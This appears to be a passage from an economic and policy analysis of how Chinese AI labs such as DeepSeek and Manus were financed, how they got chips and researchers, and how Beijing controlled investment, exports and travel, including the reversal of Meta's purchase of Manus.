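DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, which spared Liang the terms investors usually impose on Chinese founders. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as going public by a set date. The founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. Funds have begun to pursue founders' personal assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Chinese courts will therefore enforce a contract against an entrepreneur, even if they will not restrain the government, so a founder with a long research plan might reasonably fear his investors more than the state.

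Paying for the lab himself also let Liang accept more political risk. In the earlier data-centre example, an investor who put in 10 needed 11 back and could bear an annual risk of total loss of about 6 percent. Suppose the owner also wants the research for its own sake and values it at 3. He then needs only 8 back, so he invests if

15(1 − *p*) ≥ 8, which gives *p* ≤ 7/15, or about 47 percent.

That is about 12 percent a year, twice the ordinary investor's limit. Liang seems to be an owner of this kind. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

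A hedge fund is a convenient source of money where property is insecure. Its clients own shares that they can sell within days, so they have little to lose if a promise about the future is broken. Officials can still restrict its trading. In February 2024, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun, a rival of High-Flyer, from trading for three days because it had used computers to sell heavily as the market opened.

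High-Flyer managed roughly 60 billion yuan in the mid-2020s. If it charged clients 1 percent of their assets a year plus a fifth of their profits, and earned them a 20 percent return, its fees would come to 3 billion yuan a year, or about $420 million. That would cover 70 training runs like R1's. But paying for the $6 billion data centre described earlier would take 14 years of those fees, so the fund could support a lab that followed the leaders closely but not one that tried to overtake them.

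### Chips from before and after the controls

In 2021 High-Flyer spent about 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The United States began restricting sales of such chips to China the following year.

| Date | Change in American rules | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designs slower versions for China, including the H800 |
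| October 2023 | Bans the slower versions too | Nvidia designs the H20, which is weaker still |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, then relents in July | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Agrees to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, for a 25 percent share of the revenue | Buyers need permission from Beijing as well |

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, which cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The lab later put R1's additional training at $294,000. The two costs add up to just under $6 million, in line with the earlier estimate.

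The figure covers renting chips, not buying them, and DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. It was therefore not the full price of catching up with OpenAI, though it became famous as that. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, in servers worth $1.6 billion. Buying those servers would have taken nearly four years of the fund's income in the example above, so either the estimate is too high or High-Flyer earned more. Even $1.6 billion is only about a quarter of the price of the larger data centre.

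V4, which followed in April 2026, cost more to train but not vastly more. DeepSeek describes its larger version, V4 Pro, as using 49 billion parameters for each token and having learned from about 32 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore needed

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 6.5 million chip-hours on the assumptions used before, at a cost of about $13 million. This is roughly double the figure for R1 and still one fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

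V4 runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, but running a finished model is easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the lab had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. If so, DeepSeek depended on smuggled or rented hardware for training, the most important step.

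Beijing also decides which chips the lab can have. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy H200s while holding up other purchases to help Chinese chipmakers. A lab that needs such permission has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, whoever owns its shares.

### Researchers trained mostly in China

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), a Hoover Institution study, traces the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's five main papers. Of 211 authors, 197 had a past or present affiliation with a Chinese institution, according to a summary by The Decoder, and more than half had never left China to study or work. Only 24 percent, about 50 people, had any American affiliation, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States, which leaves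 about 19 with longer American experience.

The 31 people who contributed to all five papers were experienced researchers, with an average of 1,554 citations each. A few highly cited people can raise an average, but *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a 2026 update by Johnston and Zegart, also gives medians. The group's median rose from about 700 citations to 1,200 as other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

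The update also shows that American training mattered more than the 24 percent figure suggests. The 80 researchers in the newer pool with some American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China. Of all contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart take this as a sign that the United States trains people for its competitor.

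The study covers only people who co-wrote a Chinese lab's papers and leaves out those who went to Google or OpenAI and stayed, so the 70 percent is not the share of Chinese researchers who go home. It does show that enough good researchers were willing to work in Hangzhou. Russia had also trained such people, but it lost many of them in 2022. DeepSeek's staff could still leave when they built R1, because officials had not yet begun restricting their travel.

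### Votes for the state, none for Tencent

By 2026 High-Flyer's profits were no longer enough to fund DeepSeek. In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of around 400 billion yuan. Jiang and Chen report that Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of this. The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

The commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and had to promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government had set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. It invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its votes and did not have to make the same promise.

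The fund paid 1 billion yuan for a quarter of one percent of the company, so it cannot outvote Liang. Reports of the deal mention no veto or board seat like those state investors took in ByteDance. But Chinese law lets direct shareholders inspect a company's accounts, so the stake also gives the fund a way to monitor the company.

For the other investors, the terms look like the worst case in the theory of insecure property, because they can neither dismiss the manager nor get out at the first sign of political trouble. They accepted because they badly wanted a share of DeepSeek and Liang did not badly need any one of them. His 20 billion yuan also reassured them somewhat, since he would lose more than anyone if the company failed. But that commitment does not bind the government, so investors still had to guess what the state would do over five years.

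Chinese investors also had fewer alternatives than American ones. China limits how much money its citizens and companies can take abroad, so a Chinese fund that wanted to own part of a leading lab could not easily buy into OpenAI. These limits may have made investors more willing to accept DeepSeek's terms.

### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. In July, while seeking at least 10 billion yuan, it told prospective backers that it was pausing the deal. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attribute the pause partly to Liang's anger over a leaked transcript, which Bloomberg had not verified. In it he reportedly discussed the lab's reliance on Nvidia and China's persistent lag behind the United States. Such remarks were awkward to have in public because Chinese leaders wanted to present the lab as proof of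 self-reliance.

The round ended up ten times as large. DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors by the end of October, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays details first reported in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. People familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it worried that the AI boom might end. Although DeepSeek is known for running on Huawei chips, it was therefore raising money partly to buy Nvidia's.

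State investors provided about 27 percent of this money, compared with 2 percent in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two large securities firms, which each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund added 1 billion yuan.

The 27 percent is a share of the money raised, not of the company. Company records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* value DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the round. The state's part of the October money therefore bought

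0.27 × 105.5 ÷ 615.5 ≈ 4.6 percent,

and with the stake from June it owns a little under 5 percent. Liang still controls the company. The second-round investors hold 17.3 percent between them through a single partnership, an arrangement that lets one manager vote all the shares together.

Both rounds are strong evidence against the idea that a Chinese technology company needs to rely on foreign law. DeepSeek has no Cayman parent or foreign listings, as Alibaba does, yet it raised $23 billion, including Liang's own money, through partnerships and a company registered in mainland China. That is enough for almost four of the $6 billion data centres. Yicai Global calls the second round the largest venture financing a Chinese AI company has ever secured.

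### Do Chinese firms want the government as an investor?

The growth in state money has three plausible explanations. Liang may have wanted powerful shareholders who would defend him. He may have had no polite way to refuse state investors. Or state companies may have had the cash when he decided to raise more.

In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu report a field experiment on how Chinese firms see such investors. They worked with the leading service company for China's venture capital and private equity industry. There, investors such as insurers, companies and government bodies give money to management firms, which choose start-ups to invest it in. The respondents included both investors and management firms, and together managed nearly $1 trillion.

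The researchers made up profiles of potential partners and randomly varied their features, including whether they had government ties. A simple comparison of real investors would have been misleading, because government investors may also be larger or more patient than private ones. Respondents knew the profiles were invented, but they also knew the service company would use their ratings to match them with real partners, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

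The average management firm rated investors with government ties lower than otherwise similar private investors. This dislike was strongest among the best-performing private firms and absent among government-owned firms. Answers to further questions suggested that the main reason was political interference in business decisions.

This is evidence against a strong version of selective protection. If a government investor gave firms valuable protection, private firms should have been eager to have one. For the average firm, any such benefit was evidently smaller than the harm from interference. It also suggests that state money tends to reach weaker managers, because the best ones try to avoid it.

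DeepSeek's first three years fit that result well. The October round fits it less well, since the lab had more willing investors than it needed and still took 28 billion yuan from the state. Interference may have worried Liang less because most of his investors had no votes. Protection may also be worth more to a nationally famous lab than to an ordinary fund. The experiment compared investors who were alike in every other way, whereas China Mobile also owns data centres and has about a billion customers. And the respondents were fund managers, who may not think like a lab's founder.

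Other sources of money had also shrunk. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023, according to Wang. By 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds. The United States has barred its investors from backing advanced Chinese AI since January 2025. Lazarus (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that China's planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in April 2026 not to take American money without its approval. A founder who wanted $16 billion in 2026 had to look mostly to Chinese companies and the Chinese state.

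China's national investment funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but they invest through local governments and private managers who want results in three to five. Local officials change posts about that often and prefer projects they can show at their next review. Many also require companies to invest in their area. DeepSeek has so far attracted enough investor interest to avoid many such conditions, but a less famous lab might have to build a data centre where an official wants one.

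### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

DeepSeek's rivals got their money in other ways. The valuations below come from Jiang and Chen and date from June 2026.

| Lab | Founder or origin | Early money | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | His hedge fund | $59 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Researchers from Tsinghua University | Venture funds, technology companies and several city governments | $95 billion |
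| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate in the United States | Venture funds and Alibaba | $30 billion |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | Venture funds and technology companies | $17.7 billion |

These valuations can change fast. Zhipu's had fallen to $65 billion by mid-July, and DeepSeek's rose by more than half between June and October, partly because of the new investment.

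All four labs have trained near-frontier models, so a lab does not need a rich founder to do so. Zhipu took money from local governments early and still built one of China's best open-weight models, which is evidence against the view that state investors ruin a lab. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, citing its help for China's military modernisation. Moonshot depended on its largest backer, Alibaba, which bought about 36 percent of it in 2024 while building a competing model, Qwen.

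All four could seek money in a Chinese market full of technology companies and funds able to make large investments. China had Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan and dozens of local governments that wanted an AI champion, while Russia had only Yandex and Sber. If one investor turned a founder down or demanded too much, another might say yes. By mid-2023 Chinese developers had released at least 130 language models, Wang writes, and many of their makers have since closed or changed business. Having so many developers was very wasteful, but it meant that no single official had to pick the winner in advance. Frey's argument for decentralised competition therefore applies rather well to China, although he presents the country as a warning.

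### Ideas and answers from American labs

DeepSeek built on research that freer countries had published. Google researchers described the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI, a California lab, was the first to show that a model could do much better if it learned to reason at length, but it kept the method secret. DeepSeek worked out its own method and published it with R1 four months later, so that labs everywhere could use it. It has also published ways to make models cheaper to run, which Sber and others have adopted.

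Distillation is a more direct kind of dependence. In 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, Just Security reports. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to TechInformed. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. That was more than three times Moonshot's average rate that summer and about half of Alibaba's.

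In a joint advisory on 8 September, three American security agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, not just a supplement to it (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). Caixin Global (2026) adds that the agencies consider DeepSeek's claims about R1's small computing budget false, because the model learned from the outputs of American models.

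The evidence of copying is weaker for R1 than for DeepSeek's later models. CyberScoop's list of the systems DeepSeek allegedly copied includes Grok 4, which came out six months after R1 and so could not have been used to train it. DeepSeek has said that V3's training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately copy their reasoning for R1. Using another model's answers would not change how many chip-hours DeepSeek's own training took, but it would mean that someone else had paid part of the cost of finding out what to teach the model.

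The savings are hard to judge from the number of exchanges. If July's 12.1 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 24 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the tokens used in V4's main training run. But the last stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so a few million good answers from a stronger model could make a large difference at that stage. They would help more with reasoning and coding than with basic knowledge of language.

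Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek and want tighter rules against it, but other American companies disagree. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter saying that distillation is an ordinary research technique and that governments should use narrower rules against unlawful extraction. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the American labs have lobbied rather than sued. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

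### The investigation into users' data

Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. These customers were using certain coding tools and thought a DeepSeek model was answering. According to Anthropic, the requests included a Chinese technology company's internal plans, material from engineers building a case system for a Chinese city's police, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Moonshot had allegedly done the same with surveillance records from a user probably linked to the Chinese military.

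The Chinese authorities had rejected American complaints about distillation, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said on 9 September that China's AI came from scientific self-reliance. The authorities took the claim about customers' data much more seriously. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, relaying The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven labs Anthropic had named and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Russian state agency Sputnik adds that officials visited both companies' offices to question executives and staff. On 22 September the investigation was still open, with no penalty, and neither company had commented.

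Alibaba's distillation campaign was by far the largest, with 151 million exchanges, but it was not the focus. Beijing apparently objected to Chinese secrets reaching an American company rather than to Chinese labs learning from one. The regulator can order a product off the market without going to court. A practice that saved DeepSeek research costs therefore gave the state a good, and probably popular, reason to intervene in the company.

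The investigation does not seem to have worried investors much. Excluding the new money, the October valuation was 510 billion yuan. In July, before anyone knew of the investigation, DeepSeek had been seeking a valuation of at least 480 billion. Its backers either expected a mild outcome or thought state shareholders would help secure one.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese labs could also use American technology by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

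DeepSeek is probably better placed than Moonshot, since it has more cash and has already adapted its models to Huawei's chips. But money cannot quickly solve the chip shortage. Anthropic points out that China still cannot make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Two of DeepSeek's new shareholders, the memory maker CXMT and the chip manufacturer SMIC, are among the companies trying to fill such gaps, and their investment gives them a customer with an interest in their success.

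### An exception to the rule, or a follower that nobody noticed

This history can be read as evidence that a frontier lab can do without the rule of law. DeepSeek had money, researchers and chips, and it built a model that shook American stock markets. No one has taken the company from Liang. When he sought outside money, some of the best-informed investors in China put in about $20 billion in addition to his own investment, even though the terms gave most of them hardly any rights.

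On the other reading, DeepSeek succeeded because it needed little from Chinese institutions. It was a side project of a hedge fund, with no outside shareholders and few customers to protect. Its training runs were cheap, and it learned from American research and perhaps from the outputs of American models. Officials had little reason to interfere with a lab that hardly anyone had heard of, and by the time they noticed it, it was too useful to harm. This reading fits the narrower version of Kiselev's claim, that such countries can follow but not lead.

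The second reading explains more of what happened up to January 2025. Liang's fund could pay for R1, and he could afford to lose the money, but the fund could not pay for a data centre of the size the American leaders were building. Funding a lab this way would not have got Liang to the frontier, but it remains open to other rich founders in countries with weak courts, provided they can buy chips and hire researchers.

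The 2026 funding rounds are better evidence for the first reading, because outside investors had to judge the political risk for themselves and willingly took a large risk. But the hold-up problem starts only once the money has been spent, and DeepSeek is only now starting to spend heavily. It has a state shareholder with voting rights, and Beijing has not announced that its investigation is closed.

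## Manus: a sale to Meta reversed by Beijing

While DeepSeek's founder kept his company in China and let the state buy shares, the founders of Manus moved theirs to Singapore and sold it to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Beijing then ordered both sides to undo the sale. Manus sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or data analysis with little supervision. It is not a frontier lab, and China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) notes that it built its agents on existing Western language models. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether China can train leading models, and more on whether a successful AI founder can leave.

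### From Wuhan to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, with offices in Beijing and in Wuhan, where he had studied. Tencent had backed his previous start-up, which made tools for its WeChat app. Sun (2025) gives investors' valuations of Butterfly Effect at each stage before the sale.

| Date | Buyers or main investors | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
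| February 2023 | ZhenFund, a Chinese venture fund | $14 million |
| August 2023 | ZhenFund | $50 million |
| November 2024 | HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China), Tencent, ZhenFund and others | $85 million |
| April 2025 | Benchmark, an American venture fund | Nearly $500 million |
| December 2025 | Meta | About $2 billion |
| August 2026 | Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and others | $2 billion |

The jump in early 2025 followed the launch of Manus in March, which Chinese state media celebrated as the next DeepSeek. Benchmark then led a $75 million funding round. In May the Republican senator John Cornyn attacked Benchmark for subsidising China's AI (Fortune, 2025). The US Treasury also reviewed whether the investment complied with American limits on funding Chinese technology, according to the research firm Sacra.

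That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* points out that many Chinese start-ups have registered in Singapore to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China. Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a company registers there but keeps working in China. Manus went further than that, and further than Alibaba, which has a Cayman parent but kept its staff and servers in China. Manus moved the people who wrote its software and did not offer its product in China.

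Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Nine months after its launch, Manus was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. A Meta spokesperson promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. The promise would have reassured Washington, but it also showed Beijing that a celebrated Chinese company was about to become wholly American.

### An order of one sentence

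On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred Xiao from leaving China, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

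The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, explains why Beijing used its rules for reviewing foreign investment. Rules on technology exports and data transfers could have let officials punish Manus for moving its code, but not change who owned the company. Competition law could have let them change the ownership, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. The foreign investment rules, in force since 2021, let the planning agency examine and prohibit any foreign purchase that might affect national security, even one that nobody had reported.

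No government agency had used these rules to reverse a completed deal before. The order also referred to the Manus "project" rather than any particular company, which O'Melveny reads as a way of reaching the Chinese business behind the Singaporean one. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so no court could overturn the order, though the parties could negotiate over how to carry it out.

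The export rules may still have mattered as a threat. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), the lawyer Zhan Kai argued that moving Manus's code to Singapore could have required a licence. In his view, Manus had no foundation model of its own, but its methods for planning tasks, using tools and remembering earlier steps might be on China's list of restricted technologies.

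A Chinese agency cannot send police to Singapore or California, but Meta probably complied because China had leverage over both the founder and the buyer. Xiao was in China and could not leave. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, roughly a tenth of its revenue and nine times the price of Manus. Foreign law protected the ownership of a Singaporean company, but it could not protect a founder who returned to China or an American buyer with customers there.

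Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period after the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that the original founders were running it by early September.

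### Who gained and who lost

Tencent is now Manus's largest shareholder. It took over Benchmark's former stake when it and other early investors bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). But Tencent expected to hold only a minority of the shares, and *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Manus would not become part of Tencent's business. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from a group led by the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

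Benchmark did best out of the affair. The company's value quadrupled in the eight months between Benchmark's investment and the sale to Meta, and Benchmark did not take part in the buyback, so it apparently kept its profit. For the Chinese investors, the sale and the buyback roughly cancelled out, except that Tencent also had to pay for Benchmark's old stake.

Meta got its money back, but probably not the full value of what it gave up. At 4 percent, it missed about $50 million in interest on $2 billion over seven and a half months. It may have lost much more from Manus's growth. Manus's annualized revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by July, so the buyers paid four to five times revenue, whereas Meta had paid 16 to 20 times. If a willing buyer would have paid ten times revenue, Manus was worth $4 billion to $5 billion and Meta lost at least half of that, which would count as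 expropriation by the definition used here. However, one person familiar with the company doubted that Manus could keep growing at that pace outside Meta. If its customers were likely to leave, $2 billion may have been a fair price.

The founders' losses are harder to measure in money. They got their company back with much more revenue than when they sold it, and they had new investors within weeks. But they can no longer count on selling to an American company, and having fewer possible buyers usually lowers the price. They may also lose suppliers, because the business relies on Western models. Anthropic, for example, has refused since September 2025 to sell its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms.

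Nor is it clear how Singaporean the company will remain. The Financial Times's sources expected it to stay there, but 可 (2026), in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, gives the parent company that announced the October funding as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.)

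Alvin Jiang, a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin, co-founded Boyu, one of the new investors. An ally with such connections resembles the powerful third party who protected Mexican companies under Porfirio Díaz. But Boyu is also a large and experienced technology investor, and Manus may simply have wanted its money.

### Controls on people, technology and money

According to the South Korean site iNews24 (2026), China had long restricted travel by some university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. Early in 2026 it began requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission to go abroad. In September officials began telling some founders and executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese report citing Bloomberg,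 says the family requirement is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

Separate border rules, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), took effect on 15 September. They let the commerce ministry and other agencies stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans for offences committed abroad last between six months and three years, but the rules set no time limit for technology cases. Officials are supposed to explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it, but they can skip this if telling the person might harm national security. That exception could cover most of the AI cases in which someone would want to appeal.

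The effect of these rules is easy to exaggerate. They do not require citizens in general to get approval before travelling, as *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, emphasises. Ministries could already bar people from travelling on national security grounds under a law in force since 2013, and they had apparently stopped Xiao months before the new text appeared. The new rules make breaking an export rule an explicit reason for losing the right to travel. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can easily adjust such vague categories, and that outsiders will learn how far they reach only from cases.

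On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal would, for example, ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find security flaws. While the ministries consult the public, companies must register before exporting any technology on the proposed list.

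*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, explains changes to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. It quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that companies would automatically get licences to publish open-source AI, or to export technology to computing centres they build and run abroad. The rules would not apply to foreigners using a Chinese model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests), but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers could require a licence.

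Under this plan, a company could sell AI to foreign customers from Hangzhou or Beijing, but it would need permission to move a restricted model or agent system out of China. That would make it much harder for a startup like Manus to become a foreign company.

Investment also needs approval. In April, China told several leading start-ups not to accept American investment without permission, as described in the account of DeepSeek's investors, and new rules cover Chinese investment abroad. The Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), relaying the same Bloomberg report as Newtalk, says the sale of Manus made officials more afraid of losing technology and talent, and lists the limits on American investment among the sale's consequences.

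### Why a founder might leave earlier

Controls keep trained people in China today, but they also affect where future founders start their companies. Suppose a start-up in China has a 20 percent chance of success. Success is worth 150 to the founder if the company can later move abroad or sell to a foreign buyer, and 100 if it can't. A successful company started abroad is also worth 150, but success is less likely there because the founder knows fewer engineers and investors.

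Without controls, starting in China is worth 0.20 × 150 = 30, so the founder leaves first only if the chance of success abroad, *p*, is above 20 percent. With controls, starting in China is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20. The founder now leaves first if

150*p* > 20, which gives *p* > 13 percent.

Founders with a 15 percent chance abroad would have started in China before the controls but would now start elsewhere. Those who mainly want to serve Chinese customers would stay in China with or without the controls.

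The government can still gain from controls for a while. Suppose 100 founders start companies in China when there are no controls, 20 succeed, and half of those move away. China keeps ten successful companies. If controls stop successful founders from leaving, China needs only 50 founders to start there to get the same ten. So it gains unless at least half of the founders start their companies abroad instead. But this calculation treats all companies as equally valuable, and the founders with the best prospects abroad may also be the most likely to build something new.

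The gains also arrive sooner than the losses. Officials can count the executives who did not emigrate this year, but they will never be able to count the companies that students decided to start in London or San Francisco. Bloomberg's report similarly concluded that ambitious specialists may feel they have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. These losses are still a prediction, because the controls are less than a year old.

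Exit controls may also increase the risk of seizure for owners who stay. As the earlier data-centre example showed, a ruler has a reason not to seize a lab if its researchers can leave. A government that keeps them in the country has less to lose by seizing the lab.

### Where Chinese AI researchers settle

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which traced researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It counted the country where each researcher took their first degree as their country of origin.

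| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 percent | 47 percent |
| Working in China | 11 percent | 28 percent |
| Working in the United States | 59 percent | 42 percent |

Of the leading researchers who took their first degree in China, at most 38 percent (11 ÷ 29) were working there in 2019 and at most 60 percent (28 ÷ 47) in 2022. These maximums assume that everyone working in China also took their first degree there. The true shares were probably only slightly lower, since few foreigners work in Chinese labs. China was thus keeping a growing share of its leading researchers years before it restricted their travel. Good universities, high pay, companies such as Alibaba and the greater difficulty of getting an American visa are more likely reasons than the restrictions.

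The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is consistent with the DeepSeek study, which left out people who had gone to American labs and stayed.

These figures suggest that travel controls target a fairly small problem. Most new researchers were already staying, and China cannot restrict those who live abroad. The controls may have their largest effect on people abroad who are thinking of going back. A Chinese researcher at Google who is thinking of joining DeepSeek now has to consider whether their family will be able to visit California again. DeepSeek's reliance on returnees suggests that losing such people would hurt. MacroPolo's figures end in 2022 and Carnegie's in 2025, so neither can show whether returns have fallen since the controls began.

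### Beijing's reasons and the American comparison

Beijing has given no reasons for the Manus order beyond national security, but it has defended its technology controls more broadly. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use some of the listed AI systems to attack infrastructure, military networks and government computers. The spokesperson presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country, and said that most AI technology would remain free to export. The concern about attacks is reasonable for software that writes malicious code, but it is a less convincing explanation for reversing the sale of Manus, a product that books tickets and writes reports.

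A stronger argument for the Manus order is that a security review would be pointless if a company could avoid it by moving abroad a few months before a sale. Manus's founders had trained in China and developed its first product there. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, sees the case as a signal that China will not tolerate companies avoiding its rules this way. The United States had cut China off from advanced chips and discouraged American investment there, so Chinese leaders had little reason to let an American company buy one of their best-known AI start-ups.

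The American government does much of what China did to Meta. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which it had finished buying more than a year earlier. Kunlun sold it for about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid. American export controls also apply to American technology in other countries, so the United States is poorly placed to object that Beijing applied its rules in Singapore.

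The comparison is weaker on appeals. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese businessmen, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Ralls sued. An appeals court could not review the president's judgement about national security, but it ruled in 2014 that the government had taken the company's property without due process and that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Beijing gave Manus and Meta a one-sentence decision, and they had no comparable court to appeal to.

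The comparison with the United States fails almost completely for controls on people. The United States limits what its companies may sell, what its investors may fund and which foreigners may work with sensitive technology, but it does not require leading AI researchers at private companies to get permission to travel abroad. The Treasury could review Benchmark's investment in Manus without any of the firm's partners losing the right to leave the country.

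## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: imported researchers, law and chips

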